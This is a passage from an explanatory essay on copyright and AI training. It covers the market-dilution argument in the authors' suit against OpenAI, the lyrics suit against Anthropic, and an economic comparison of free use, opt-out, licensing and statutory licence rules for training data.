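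As with Books3, comparing books inside and outside the training data can't disprove dilution, because dilution would harm both groups. Leonard's result is evidence only against losses specific to the books OpenAI trained on.

The sales trend is better evidence against dilution, since it could reveal a loss that all books share. But it has no unaffected group to compare with, so a rise in demand for other reasons could hide the loss. Leonard also left out some books with low sales. The plaintiffs include George R.R. Martin and other famous authors, whom Chhabria thought unlikely to lose many readers to AI. Stable sales of their books would reveal little about beginners, who might belong to the proposed class of authors. (Stein has not yet certified that class.)

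OpenAI says the plaintiffs have no sales estimate of their own. They rely on the growing share of books written by AI, predictions by OpenAI's own staff, and top-selling AI books. A year earlier, OpenAI had asked for their evidence of harm to the book industry, calling market harm a "core" issue (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says Authors Must Show Industry Harm Evidence in AI Suit*, 2025). The share of new titles doesn't measure lost sales, and none of this evidence separates the effect of training from other competition.

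#### Did OpenAI need the books?

The authors argue under the first factor that OpenAI didn't need their books to build a useful general-purpose model, and under the fourth that the model can compete with them because it was trained on books like theirs. These arguments seem to conflict, but both can be true if novels contribute little to a model's ability to write computer code and a lot to its ability to write novels.

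OpenAI also makes two arguments that appear to conflict. It says that it needed enormous amounts of text, including whole books, but that any single work made an infinitesimal difference. These could both be true if the books are redundant, because one book may be easy to replace even when the whole collection isn't. Researchers could test both sides' claims by training models with and without in-copyright novels, then separately measuring the changes in general ability and fiction sales.

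#### Reproduction, downloading and licence fees

The evidence of losses from reproduction is weak. OpenAI says that at most 0.7 per million ChatGPT conversations in the evidence (0.00007 percent) reproduced text from the plaintiffs' books. An expert for the plaintiffs made more than 5.3 million attempts to extract text and got three passages longer than 300 words, all from Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. The longest was 1,899 words, about 0.6 percent of the book. In the Google case, experts had pieced together 16 percent of a book from snippets, and the authors still lost.

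The plaintiffs also say that downloading their books from the pirate library LibGen caused harm in itself. Judges in the earlier book cases disagreed about this. The judge in the Anthropic case treated piracy as a separate issue from training and sent it to trial, while Chhabria thought the purpose of the downloads mattered. OpenAI replies that it could have borrowed the books or bought them used, and that one lost sale per title isn't significant. Piracy research can't show what OpenAI would have done, since a displacement rate for students who download albums doesn't apply to a company collecting training data. The research is more useful for estimating what would happen if everyone downloaded books instead of buying them.

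The authors count more than 120 publicly disclosed licensing deals between AI companies and content owners, and put total payments for using books in training at well over $1 billion. They compare this market to the one in a 1994 case, where the Second Circuit counted lost photocopying fees as harm because a licensing system already existed. The Copyright Clearance Center, which ran that system, now offers AI licences too. OpenAI answers that negotiating for an individual book would cost far more than the book adds to a model. This is another reason to study groups of works, because a collective licence could be worth negotiating even if a licence for one book isn't.

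### The study that the authors gave up

On 6 October 2026, Stein barred the class plaintiffs from citing or relying on *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, the study of self-published e-books by their expert Tuhin Chakrabarty and his colleagues. The one-paragraph order (docket entry 2090) also struck a supplemental report by Michael Lasinski, another of the plaintiffs' experts.

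Stein granted the motion by OpenAI and Microsoft "without opposition" because the plaintiffs had announced four days earlier that they would no longer use the study, as PayAuthors reports. He did not find the study unreliable. The companies had alleged that the plaintiffs' lawyers funded the study. The plaintiffs and the study's authors denied this in sworn declarations, and the order doesn't address the allegation.

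The order applies only to two class cases, one brought by the Authors Guild and the other by a group of authors in a suit known as Alter, and it leaves the plaintiffs' other evidence of market harm in place. Losing the study still matters, because its finding that new human-written books earned less at launch was more relevant than a count of AI titles. But the study couldn't separate the training effect from other causes, so it couldn't have proved on its own the harm that Chhabria described.

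### Song lyrics

In March 2026 Universal, Concord and ABKCO asked a California judge to rule that Anthropic had infringed their rights in the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training on them and through Claude's output (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic filed its own motion in April, arguing that training was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude outputs.

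At a hearing in October, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Those categories also matter to an economist, because they can reduce income in different ways. A lyric is short enough to fit in a single answer, so reproducing it could replace a visit to a licensed lyrics site. If Claude instead writes a new song, any lost income is dilution. An estimate that combines the two won't help a judge who accepts only one of them as harm.

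The judge had not ruled by early December. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in November a judge dismissed a separate suit covering more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend it.

### Is dilution a harm or ordinary competition?

Supporters of the dilution theory point out that the law refers to the effect on a work's market or value and doesn't mention similar outputs. They also argue that copyright exists to give authors a reason to write, and that a lost sale weakens that reason even if the competing book contains none of the author's sentences.

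Rightsholders' strongest argument is that the copying helped create the competitor. Kang quotes a brief in which entertainment unions cite an early OpenAI employee, who predicted that as models improved, genre novelists would worry about losing their place on Amazon. Publishers told the court that they could lose visibility as well as revenue. In its brief for the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance argues that a transformative purpose doesn't by itself settle whether a use is fair.

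Opponents reply that copyright has never protected authors from new books in the same genre. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, can't stop others from publishing romances that don't copy hers. Authors Alliance, a group that supports broad fair use, calls dilution "ordinary competition" and warns that courts would apply the theory to other technologies.

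The Department of Justice argues that under the dilution theory, Joan Didion, for example, would have owed Ernest Hemingway money. As a teenager, she typed out his stories to learn how his sentences worked, and she later published books that competed with his.

Didion's case shows that copying followed by competition can't be enough to defeat fair use. Scale could still matter, because judges assess fair use case by case and a model can produce books far faster than Didion or any other person. Christopher Yoo argues, in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, that scale can make a recognised injury worse but can't turn lawful competition into an injury. People who think copyright protects only expression will agree with him, but those who think it protects the incentive to write will find it strange to ignore the largest threat to that incentive.

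Sag, who supports neither side, objects that individual rights are a poor fit for a speculative collective harm. The economics supports part of this objection, because the loss is easier to attribute to a large group of works than to one author. A class action could reduce that mismatch. Sag also accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may sometimes count as harm, so he doesn't limit the fourth factor to word-for-word copies.

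An estimate can test the claim that copying made the competition possible, but it can't settle whether the law recognises dilution. If readers bought just as many AI novels when the model was trained without in-copyright fiction, the authors' argument would fail even under Chhabria's reasoning.

### Which effect each theory requires

| Legal theory | What the estimate has to isolate | How judges have treated the theory |
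|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces the work | Sales lost because people read the copied text instead of buying the work | Widely accepted, but the authors in the Meta and Anthropic cases had no such evidence |
| A mass of new works dilutes the market | The training effect for a large group of works | Chhabria favoured it in dicta; the judge in the Anthropic case rejected it |
| The new works exploit protected expression (Yoo's test) | The part of the training effect due to that expression, not to genre, facts or general style | Proposed by a scholar in 2026 |
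| The defendant copied a rival's material to build a competing product | Customers lost to that product who would have stayed if the defendant had built it without the copying | The Third Circuit rejected fair use in the Ross case |
| The defendant avoided a licence fee | The price of a similar licence for the same use | Rejected in the Meta and Anthropic cases; accepted by the trial court in the Ross case |
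| The defendant downloaded pirated copies | Purchases replaced by free copies if such downloading became widespread | The judges in the Meta and Anthropic cases disagreed about whether to treat it separately from training |

The total effect alone doesn't prove any of these theories. It can still help a developer, because if AI as a whole has hardly reduced sales, training is unlikely to have reduced them much. But if AI also helps authors in ways unrelated to training on their works, those gains could hide a loss from training.

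The developer has to prove fair use under every theory in the table. If the defence fails, an author who wants compensation for lost sales has to show that the infringement caused them, so she needs an estimate for her own books. She can instead ask for statutory damages, which don't require proof of lost sales. The court sets an amount per work within limits fixed by law.

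## Use an estimate to choose a rule on access to training data

A legislature couldn't decide which rule to adopt from an estimate of lost sales alone, even if the estimate were perfect. A judge in a fair use case asks whether one company's copying harmed particular copyright owners, but a legislature choosing a rule for every developer also has to consider readers, people who use AI, and authors who haven't started writing yet.

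Suppose a reader buys an AI-written e-book for $3 instead of a human-written one for $10 and enjoys it just as much. The author and her publisher lose $10, the reader saves $7, and the seller of the AI book receives $3. Since an e-book costs almost nothing to deliver, the gains equal the loss. Lawmakers may still think this transfer is unfair, but society is poorer only if the author then gives up on a future book that would have been worth more to readers than it would have cost to write.

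### From lost sales to missing books

The economic case for protecting authors' income therefore depends on a sequence of effects. AI output displaces sales, so authors expect to earn less from new books and write fewer or worse ones. Readers then have less to choose from, and developers have less new writing to train on.

A displacement estimate covers only the start of this chain. To continue it, economists need the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in new works for each 1 percent change in expected revenue. Suppose AI reduces novelists' revenue by 5 percent and the elasticity is 0.3:

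5% × 0.3 = 1.5% fewer novels

If novelists would otherwise write 200,000 books a year, 3,000 go unwritten. If each would have been worth $20,000 to readers, after subtracting the cost of writing and selling it, the loss is $60 million a year.

A ban on training on in-copyright novels would recover only the part of this loss that training causes. It would also make AI somewhat worse. Suppose the drop in quality costs 10 million users $3 each, or $30 million a year. Authors have lost 5 percent of their revenue, and whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how much of that loss training caused. If training accounts for 4 of the 5 percentage points, the ban brings back 2,400 novels worth $48 million, which is more than it costs. If training accounts for only 1 point, the ban brings back 600 novels worth $12 million, which is less than it costs.

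The harm to users is as uncertain as the benefit to readers. In Lutes's volume, Abhishek Nagaraj lists how well models perform when trained only on public-domain works as an open question. He adds that a drop in performance matters only if users notice it and care. Restrictions could also weaken competition, because large companies often have material of their own. Adobe, for example, can train on its stock-image collection, but a start-up has nothing similar.

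The value of the missing novels depends on who stops writing. If the novelists who give up would have sold very little, the average novel is a poor guide to what is lost. But de Rassenfosse and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict which works will succeed, so the missing books would probably include a few hits.

### Music after Napster

Record sales plunged after the launch of Napster, the first widely used file-sharing program, so researchers can use that period to test the link between revenue and new work. *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (Waldfogel, 2012) examines whether the quality of new music also fell.

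Waldfogel measured the quality of music in three ways in *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster* (NBER, 2012). One index combined 88 lists of the best music compiled by critics, which covered more than 16,000 works. The other two used radio airplay and sales awards. Old songs usually get less airplay than new ones, so if songs from 2001 got more airplay than expected for their age, he counted 2001 as a good year. The critics' index had been falling before Napster and was stable after 2000. The airplay and sales indexes rose after 1999.

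Lower revenue therefore didn't produce a visible decline in quality. This doesn't show that the elasticity is zero, because making music also became much cheaper. Musicians might have made even more good music if costs had fallen and revenue had not. A count of new works since AI arrived would have the same problem.

Other evidence suggests that copyright can increase supply. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study commissioned by the European Parliament, cites research by Giorcelli and Moser on Italian opera. Composers wrote more and better operas in the parts of Italy that gained copyright when Napoleon introduced French law. But Peukert also cites evidence that extending existing copyrights has hardly increased creation. The elasticity probably depends on how much creators' income changes and how soon they would receive the money.

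### Photographers who learned their pictures were training data

Kaiser and Staub (2024) report in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* that Unsplash photographers uploaded less after the site released an AI training dataset of 25,000 images that included their work in the summer of 2020. These photographers also left the site at a higher rate than usual, and professionals and successful photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs.

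Peukert, one of the researchers, says uploads fell by roughly 20 percent, about half the figure Esade gives. He also cites Lin (2024), who found a 21 percent fall on another image site that used its contributors' work for training.

We can't take the elasticity in the example above from these results, because Unsplash's photographers had no sales on the site to lose. Payment could win back people who feared losing work elsewhere, but it might not satisfy those who object to AI training on principle.

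A fall on one site can also overstate the fall in total supply. Peukert describes a study by Huang and colleagues in which contributions fell on a platform that introduced generative AI and rose on a competitor that banned it. If photographers moved to the competitor rather than stopping, the public lost few pictures.

### Four rules compared

The right rule depends heavily on how much of the loss comes from training. Suppose novelists would earn 100 without AI and 95 with it. The table shows their income under different rules, with the resulting fall in the number of novels in brackets. It assumes a statutory licence would pay them 3.

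| Rule | Training causes 4 of the 5 points | Training causes 1 of the 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Free use | 95 (1.5%) | 95 (1.5%) |
| Opt-out, used by only a few novelists | about 95 (1.5%) | about 95 (1.5%) |
| Permission required, but no deals made | 99 (0.3%) | 96 (1.2%) |
| Statutory licence | 98 (0.6%) | 98 (0.6%) |

If AI takes sales mostly through general competition, keeping novels out of training barely helps.

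#### Free use

Under free use, developers train without permission or payment. Adam Jaffe, in Lutes's volume, argues that this could be the best rule if AI has large short-term benefits, training does little harm to copyright owners, and licences cost too much to negotiate. A small training effect would therefore favour free use even if the total effect were large, although authors would still bear the losses from general competition.

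Economic models suggest that the best rule can change over time. Liang and Lu summarise a model by Yang and Zhang in which generous free use improves welfare while training data are abundant but reduces it when new human work is scarce. The best rule could also differ between fields. Peukert cites an estimate that the data used to recommend news articles lose half their value in 17 hours, whereas general training text may stay useful for years. A fall in new reporting would therefore affect developers much sooner than a fall in new novels.

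Joshua Gans's model distinguishes small models, which developers train on a particular kind of material, from large general ones. For small models, developers and copyright owners can negotiate, and copyright protection improves welfare. For large models, negotiation is too complex, and protection could raise or lower welfare. Gans therefore considers letting developers train first and harmed owners claim compensation afterwards. Courts would then need an estimate of the training effect for each claimant, which is about the hardest estimate to obtain in this field.

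Japan and Singapore have rules close to free use. Japanese law generally allows training without permission unless the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis.

#### Opt-out

An opt-out lets developers train on a work unless its owner objects. It suits losses specific to one work, such as sales of a business book lost to a chatbot's summary, because an author who opts out can hope to recover them. It does little to reduce competition from large numbers of AI-generated romances, because the model can still learn from other authors' books.

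Jaffe points out that the default matters most for owners who have too little at stake to act. An owner who would earn $2 from a licence won't spend an hour on a form to opt in or out. If most such owners don't mind training, an opt-out rule saves everyone trouble. If training would bother them more than it would benefit developers, the law should require developers to ask first. Surveys could measure how much these owners mind, which sales data can't show.

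The European Union lets copyright owners opt out of having their works used for training. Cooper and colleagues explain that Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights, and that the AI Act confirms that this applies to training. Under the Act's code of practice, developers should obey robots.txt and similar machine-readable signals. Owners can't opt out of a separate exception for scientific research.

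The opt-out is often hard to apply. Cooper and colleagues cite an audit in which about 65 percent of AI datasets had missing, wrong or ambiguous licence information. Peukert writes that a small number of owners, such as stock-photography sites, account for most opt-outs. Removing their works could leave the training data less representative without helping most creators.

#### Individual licences

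A rule that requires developers to ask permission lets each owner refuse or name a price. This rule works best when the training effect is large and a few owners control the works. A developer could then afford to pay for the works and would have few contracts to negotiate.

A small training effect reduces the owners' bargaining power, because a developer who can build nearly as good a model from public-domain books has little reason to pay for newer ones. Nagaraj similarly argues that newspapers can't charge much if online discussion forums can replace their archives in training. Authors could therefore lose many sales to general competition and still receive very low fees.

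Finding the owners also costs money. Peukert reports that the number of songwriters and publishers per track has tripled over 60 years. About 13 percent of in-copyright books in the EU are orphan works, meaning that nobody can identify or find their owners. Clearing the rights to a work can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitizing it.

Some deals may not happen even if negotiation is free, because the work is worth less to the developer than the owner demands. Jaffe argues that forcing such deals would make society worse off.

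British law is closest to this rule. It has an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. By October 2026 the government had still not said whether it would change this.

#### Statutory licences and levies

Under a statutory licence, developers may use every covered work if they pay a fee set by law. This would suit cases where authors lose a lot of income, the supply of new works responds strongly to income, and individual licences are impractical. The licence doesn't prevent sales from being lost to AI, but it gives authors another source of income.

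This is why the statutory licence pays the same in both columns of the table. If the loss comes mostly from general competition, however, the fee subsidises writing rather than compensating for training. Developers could also avoid it by training on public-domain books. A levy on all AI revenue, whatever the model's training data, would prevent that, but it would also charge developers who had never copied a protected book.

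Jaffe is sceptical of compulsory licences. He points out that copyright owners can also save on negotiation by forming voluntary collecting societies, so this saving alone doesn't justify compulsion. Without a market price, an official who sets the fee has to guess what the works are worth. Dividing the money is also difficult, because nobody can measure how much each work contributed. Jaffe suggests dividing it according to each work's sales revenue. That is practical, but it would give the most money to successful authors, who may be the least likely to stop writing.

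Payments for old works also encourage less new writing than payments for new ones. A licence fee for a novel from 1995 doesn't change how many novels came out that year, so it encourages new writing only if it gives the author time to write or makes her expect similar fees for her next book.

Several governments are considering payment for creators whose work is used as training data. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Parliament's call in 2026 to compensate creators and let them opt out. In December 2025 a committee set up by the Indian government proposed a compulsory licence, which creators could not refuse. The next US Congress may consider one too.

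### The European Parliament's model

Peukert's study compares these rules in a mathematical model and concludes that a statutory licence is best. It measures the value of AI to users roughly as:

value = (share of works available)^2.88 × existing works × (freshness)^0.5

Freshness is the number of new works divided by the number needed to keep the training data up to date, capped at 1. Because the exponent is 2.88, leaving out some works reduces the value of AI more than proportionally. The benefit to society depends on the square of this value, because better AI attracts more users and is worth more to each of them.

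The table gives the results in billions of dollars a year. Creators' income is their licence fees minus the cost of making additional works.

| Rule | Total benefit | Creators' net licence income |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | 98.8 | 0.003 |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | 84.6 | 32.2 |
| Free use | 79.8 | 0 |
| Free use with opt-out | 73.9 | 0 |

Creators and society as a whole would therefore prefer very different rules. The statutory licence pays creators just enough to cover the cost of the extra works, but not their lost sales, which leaves them with about $3 million a year in total. The licensing market pays them over $32 billion, but prices rise so much that AI users lose nearly $42 billion.

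The advantage of the statutory licence over free use comes almost entirely from the Unsplash research. Peukert uses it to assume that without payment, creators produce 21.4 percent fewer new works. Freshness then falls to 0.786, and the value of AI falls to 0.786^0.5, or about 0.89. The benefit to society depends on the square of that value, so it falls to 0.786 of what it would have been. Without any fall in new works, free use would be worth about $101.5 billion (79.8 ÷ 0.786).

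If the number of new works fell by 1.5 percent instead, as in the novel example, free use would be worth about $100 billion. A statutory licence could then add at most $1.5 billion, compared with $19 billion in the study. The ranking might stay the same, but the gain could easily be too small to justify a new licensing system.

The cost assumptions are also doubtful. The study sets the cost of an extra work at $1.64. This figure is based on an estimate for songs and is far too low for a novel or a newspaper investigation. The study sets administrative costs at 10 percent, the average for 19 European collecting societies that mostly handle familiar kinds of work, such as music. Jaffe thinks administration could use up most of the revenue from a licence covering everything on the internet.

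Peukert's results imply that the royalty would take about half of AI companies' sales revenue, although he describes it as modest. Creators would receive $2.2 billion and the companies would keep $2.3 billion. If the AI market were larger, a lower rate would produce the same payments. Peukert argues that regulators should set the rate slightly too high rather than too low, because a small excess does little harm while a shortfall directly reduces the supply of new works.

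The model also leaves out some of the benefit of paying creators. It includes the value of new works for improving AI, but not the pleasure people get from reading or looking at them. Including that pleasure would strengthen the case for payment wherever payment increases supply. Peukert says the figures are "not policy advice" and provides an online version of the model in which people can change the assumptions.

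### Paying creators can increase displacement

Compensation could also change how many sales creators lose to AI. Luo and colleagues model a site that sells creators' work alongside AI output, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. The site trains its AI on the creators' work, and when a creator leaves, it loses that creator's work as training data.

Suppose such a site pays an illustrator 40 percent of her sales, and she needs to earn $100 a month for staying to be worthwhile. Without payment for training, she stays only if she sells at least $250 of pictures a month. The site wants to keep training on her work, so it keeps the price of human-made pictures low enough for her to make those sales.

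Now suppose the law requires the site to share its AI revenue, and her share is $120. She will stay even if she sells nothing. The site can then raise the price of human-made pictures, which pushes customers towards AI pictures. In the model, the less skilled creator loses all her sales and only supplies training data, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

Both creators earn more than without compensation. The total benefit also rises, because AI pictures match customers' tastes more closely. But customers are worse off, since human-made pictures cost more and the site charges as much for AI pictures as customers are willing to pay. As the AI improves, creators who receive compensation lose more sales but earn more from training. If creators receive no compensation, their sales stay the same as the AI improves, because the site still has to stop them from leaving.

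This result depends on the site needing each creator's work. Luo and colleagues assume that without it, the site's AI couldn't attract paying customers. By contrast, a company with a general-purpose chatbot doesn't set the price of novels, and one novelist's departure would hardly affect its model. The result is also weaker if customers struggle to get the picture they want from the AI.

Where the model does apply, a regulator can't use a displacement rate measured before a compensation law to predict the rate afterwards, because the law changes the site's prices. A regulator who judged the law only by creators' sales would count it as a failure even if the creators' incomes had risen.
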